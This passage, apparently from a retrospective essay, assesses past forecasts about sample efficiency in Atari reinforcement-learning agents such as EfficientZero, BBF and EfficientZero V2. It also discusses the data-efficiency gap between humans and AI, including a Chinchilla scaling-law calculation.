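The second prediction seems to have failed too. The BBF paper appeared in 2023, within the 24 months, but it only matched EfficientZero's average score with the same amount of data, which isn't a gain in sample efficiency. EfficientZero V2 followed in 2024, with a mean score of 2.43 and a median of 1.29, according to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026). Its mean is 25% higher than EfficientZero's, and its median is 18% or 11% higher, depending on which of Ye and colleagues' two published medians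 is used. If scores rise in proportion to play, the higher mean corresponds to a 25% gain in sample efficiency, so the improvement forecast for 2022 came about two years late.

The author had also expected a quick gain from replacing EfficientZero's consistency loss with a contrastive one. A researcher who had worked on SPR replied that his team had already tried this on Atari and found no benefit, and the author withdrew the prediction.

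These failures are evidence against the idea that improvements were plentiful, but they can't show how many remained. The essay had suggested that a lack of engineering talent and interest held the field back more than a lack of ideas, and a lack of interest would slow progress however much headroom there was.

The essay correctly predicted that research would move from single games to many tasks, and its author cited DreamerV3 and DeepMind's multi-task agent Gato as examples. The reason given was that returns on Atari would have to diminish, since another 500-fold gain in six years would let an agent learn a game in under 30 seconds, which is probably too little time to discover the rules.

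Two broader predictions from the discussion held up poorly. One reader thought model-based agents were pulling far ahead of model-free ones, but BBF closed that gap within two years. Another argued that the focus on language had distracted researchers from model-based reinforcement learning and delayed AGI. But by 2026, large language models were the agents that learned unfamiliar games in the fewest steps. Reinforcement learning has become central to training these models, but according to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, the main methods are model-free.

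Christiano's test has also supported his view so far. DayDreamer, the best-known robot result from this family of agents, used Dreamer to teach each robot a single task, which is far from showing that EfficientZero was crucial to robotics.

An older forecast, from a 2016 survey of AI experts, is harder to grade. The survey asked when an agent would outperform human novices on half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of play, with no game-specific knowledge. The experts gave a 50% chance that this would happen by 2021. When the question was worded differently, they gave a 25% chance that it would take at least 20 years.

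Twenty minutes is 18,000 environment steps, less than a fifth of the Atari 100k budget. A commenter noted that EfficientZero's mean score rose roughly in a straight line to about 1.9 after two hours, which suggests about 0.3 after 20 minutes. The survey apparently didn't define "novice", so it is unclear whether that score would beat one. It may be better than someone's first few attempts, but it is well below the professional tester's level, which the ordinary people in Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues' study mostly reached within 15 minutes.

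The forecast also covers all Atari games, not just the 26 easier ones in the benchmark. BBF roughly matched DQN on 55 games after two hours of play, and DQN beat the professional tester on 47% of games. The best evidence therefore suggests that agents can beat the tester on nearly 50% of games with six times the play the forecast allows. Unless "novice" means someone who has barely started, the target forecast for 2021 has probably not been met.

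### Brain-like learning and the limits of software

Most recent arguments start from the gap in data efficiency between people and current AI, and use the Atari agents as evidence about its cause. A 12-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while a leading language model trains on tens of trillions of tokens. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists data efficiency among six basic problems on which language models have made no progress, and concludes that AGI is still far away. Byrnes agrees that current algorithms lack something fundamental but expects the missing method to need very little hardware. He guesses that a single consumer gaming processor could run human-level AGI at human speed, and even train it from scratch.

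*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* disputes that the gap between people and deep learning is evidence of an undiscovered learning method. It attributes much of the difference to prior knowledge; people learning to drive, for example, have nearly two decades of other learning behind them. It cites DreamerV3, Dreamer 4 and EfficientZero V2 to show that known model-based methods can already learn much more from each piece of experience, and notes that developers have hardly applied these methods to language models. On this view there is headroom in data efficiency, but most of it requires more computation per example.

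In the post's examples from language-model training, methods that saved data sometimes saved computation too and sometimes required more of it. In one experiment, researchers first trained a model on 160 million tokens of synthetic grid patterns, and it then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast, which saved both data and computation. In another, they trained a model to write new documents related to those in its corpus. This recovered up to about 60% of the benefit of having 20 times as much real text, but producing the documents took extra computation. The post predicts that methods of the second kind will become more common as researchers use up the easy gains.

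The post also suggests that the brain needs less data because it is so large, with about 150 trillion synapses. A standard formula for language models limits how much this can explain. The Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022, gives the prediction error as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and the other letters are constants. Computation is roughly proportional to N × D, and at the best split of a fixed amount of it, α·A/N^α equals β·B/D^β. An infinitely large network would remove the A term entirely, so D could shrink until the B term alone equalled the old sum of the two. The data needed would fall by a factor of

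(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the original estimates, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, this is about 8.5. A corrected fit from 2024 gives about 7. The model trains on at least 100,000 times as many tokens as the child has heard words. If the formula holds far outside its tested range, size alone could explain about one of those five factors of ten.

The post attributes the rest of the gap to what children see, hear and touch, which may give them as much data as a language model's corpus. Byrnes replied that people who are blind, or both deaf and blind, are about as capable as others despite receiving far less sensory data. This is a strong objection to counting raw sensory data, but it doesn't settle how much people rely on knowledge that evolution built in. A commenter cited EMPA, the agent with hand-written theories of objects and goals, as evidence that human efficiency comes from prior knowledge rather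 than a better learning algorithm. Another objected that EMPA isn't a deep-learning system, so it can't show what deep learning would do with the same knowledge.

Byrnes also said that the post had misread his argument about driving. He had claimed that no general learning algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. The post gave a 60% chance that a hugely scaled-up EfficientZero V2, trained on about two years of varied driving, would drive as well as a person. The model would need more than 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's current on-board computer. No experiment with Atari agents tests either claim.

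Forecasters base their estimates of computation mostly on evidence other than sample efficiency. Byrnes expects AGI to need little computation, but says sample efficiency is not his main reason. He relies more on estimates of how much computing the brain does, and he regards replay and imagined practice as largely irrelevant to comparing people with AI. The post argues that training an AGI is unlikely to come within a factor of 1,000 of what the best consumer processor can do. The Atari agents support part of this argument, since they save data by computing more, but the factor of 1,000 is a judgement about how much a general system must learn, which no benchmark measures.

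*The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's site, questions whether training has become much more sample-efficient in recent years. It credits most of the improvement in AI to more and better data. If that is right, the Atari trend, in which the data needed halved about once a year until 2023, did not carry over to the systems that now matter most. There could still be a great deal of headroom, because developers with plentiful text had little reason to look for it.

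Sample efficiency in training is different from sample efficiency on a new task after training. GPT-5.6 Sol's results on the public ARC-AGI-3 games are hard to reconcile with the claim that language models have made no progress on data efficiency, even though the model was pretrained on an enormous amount of data.
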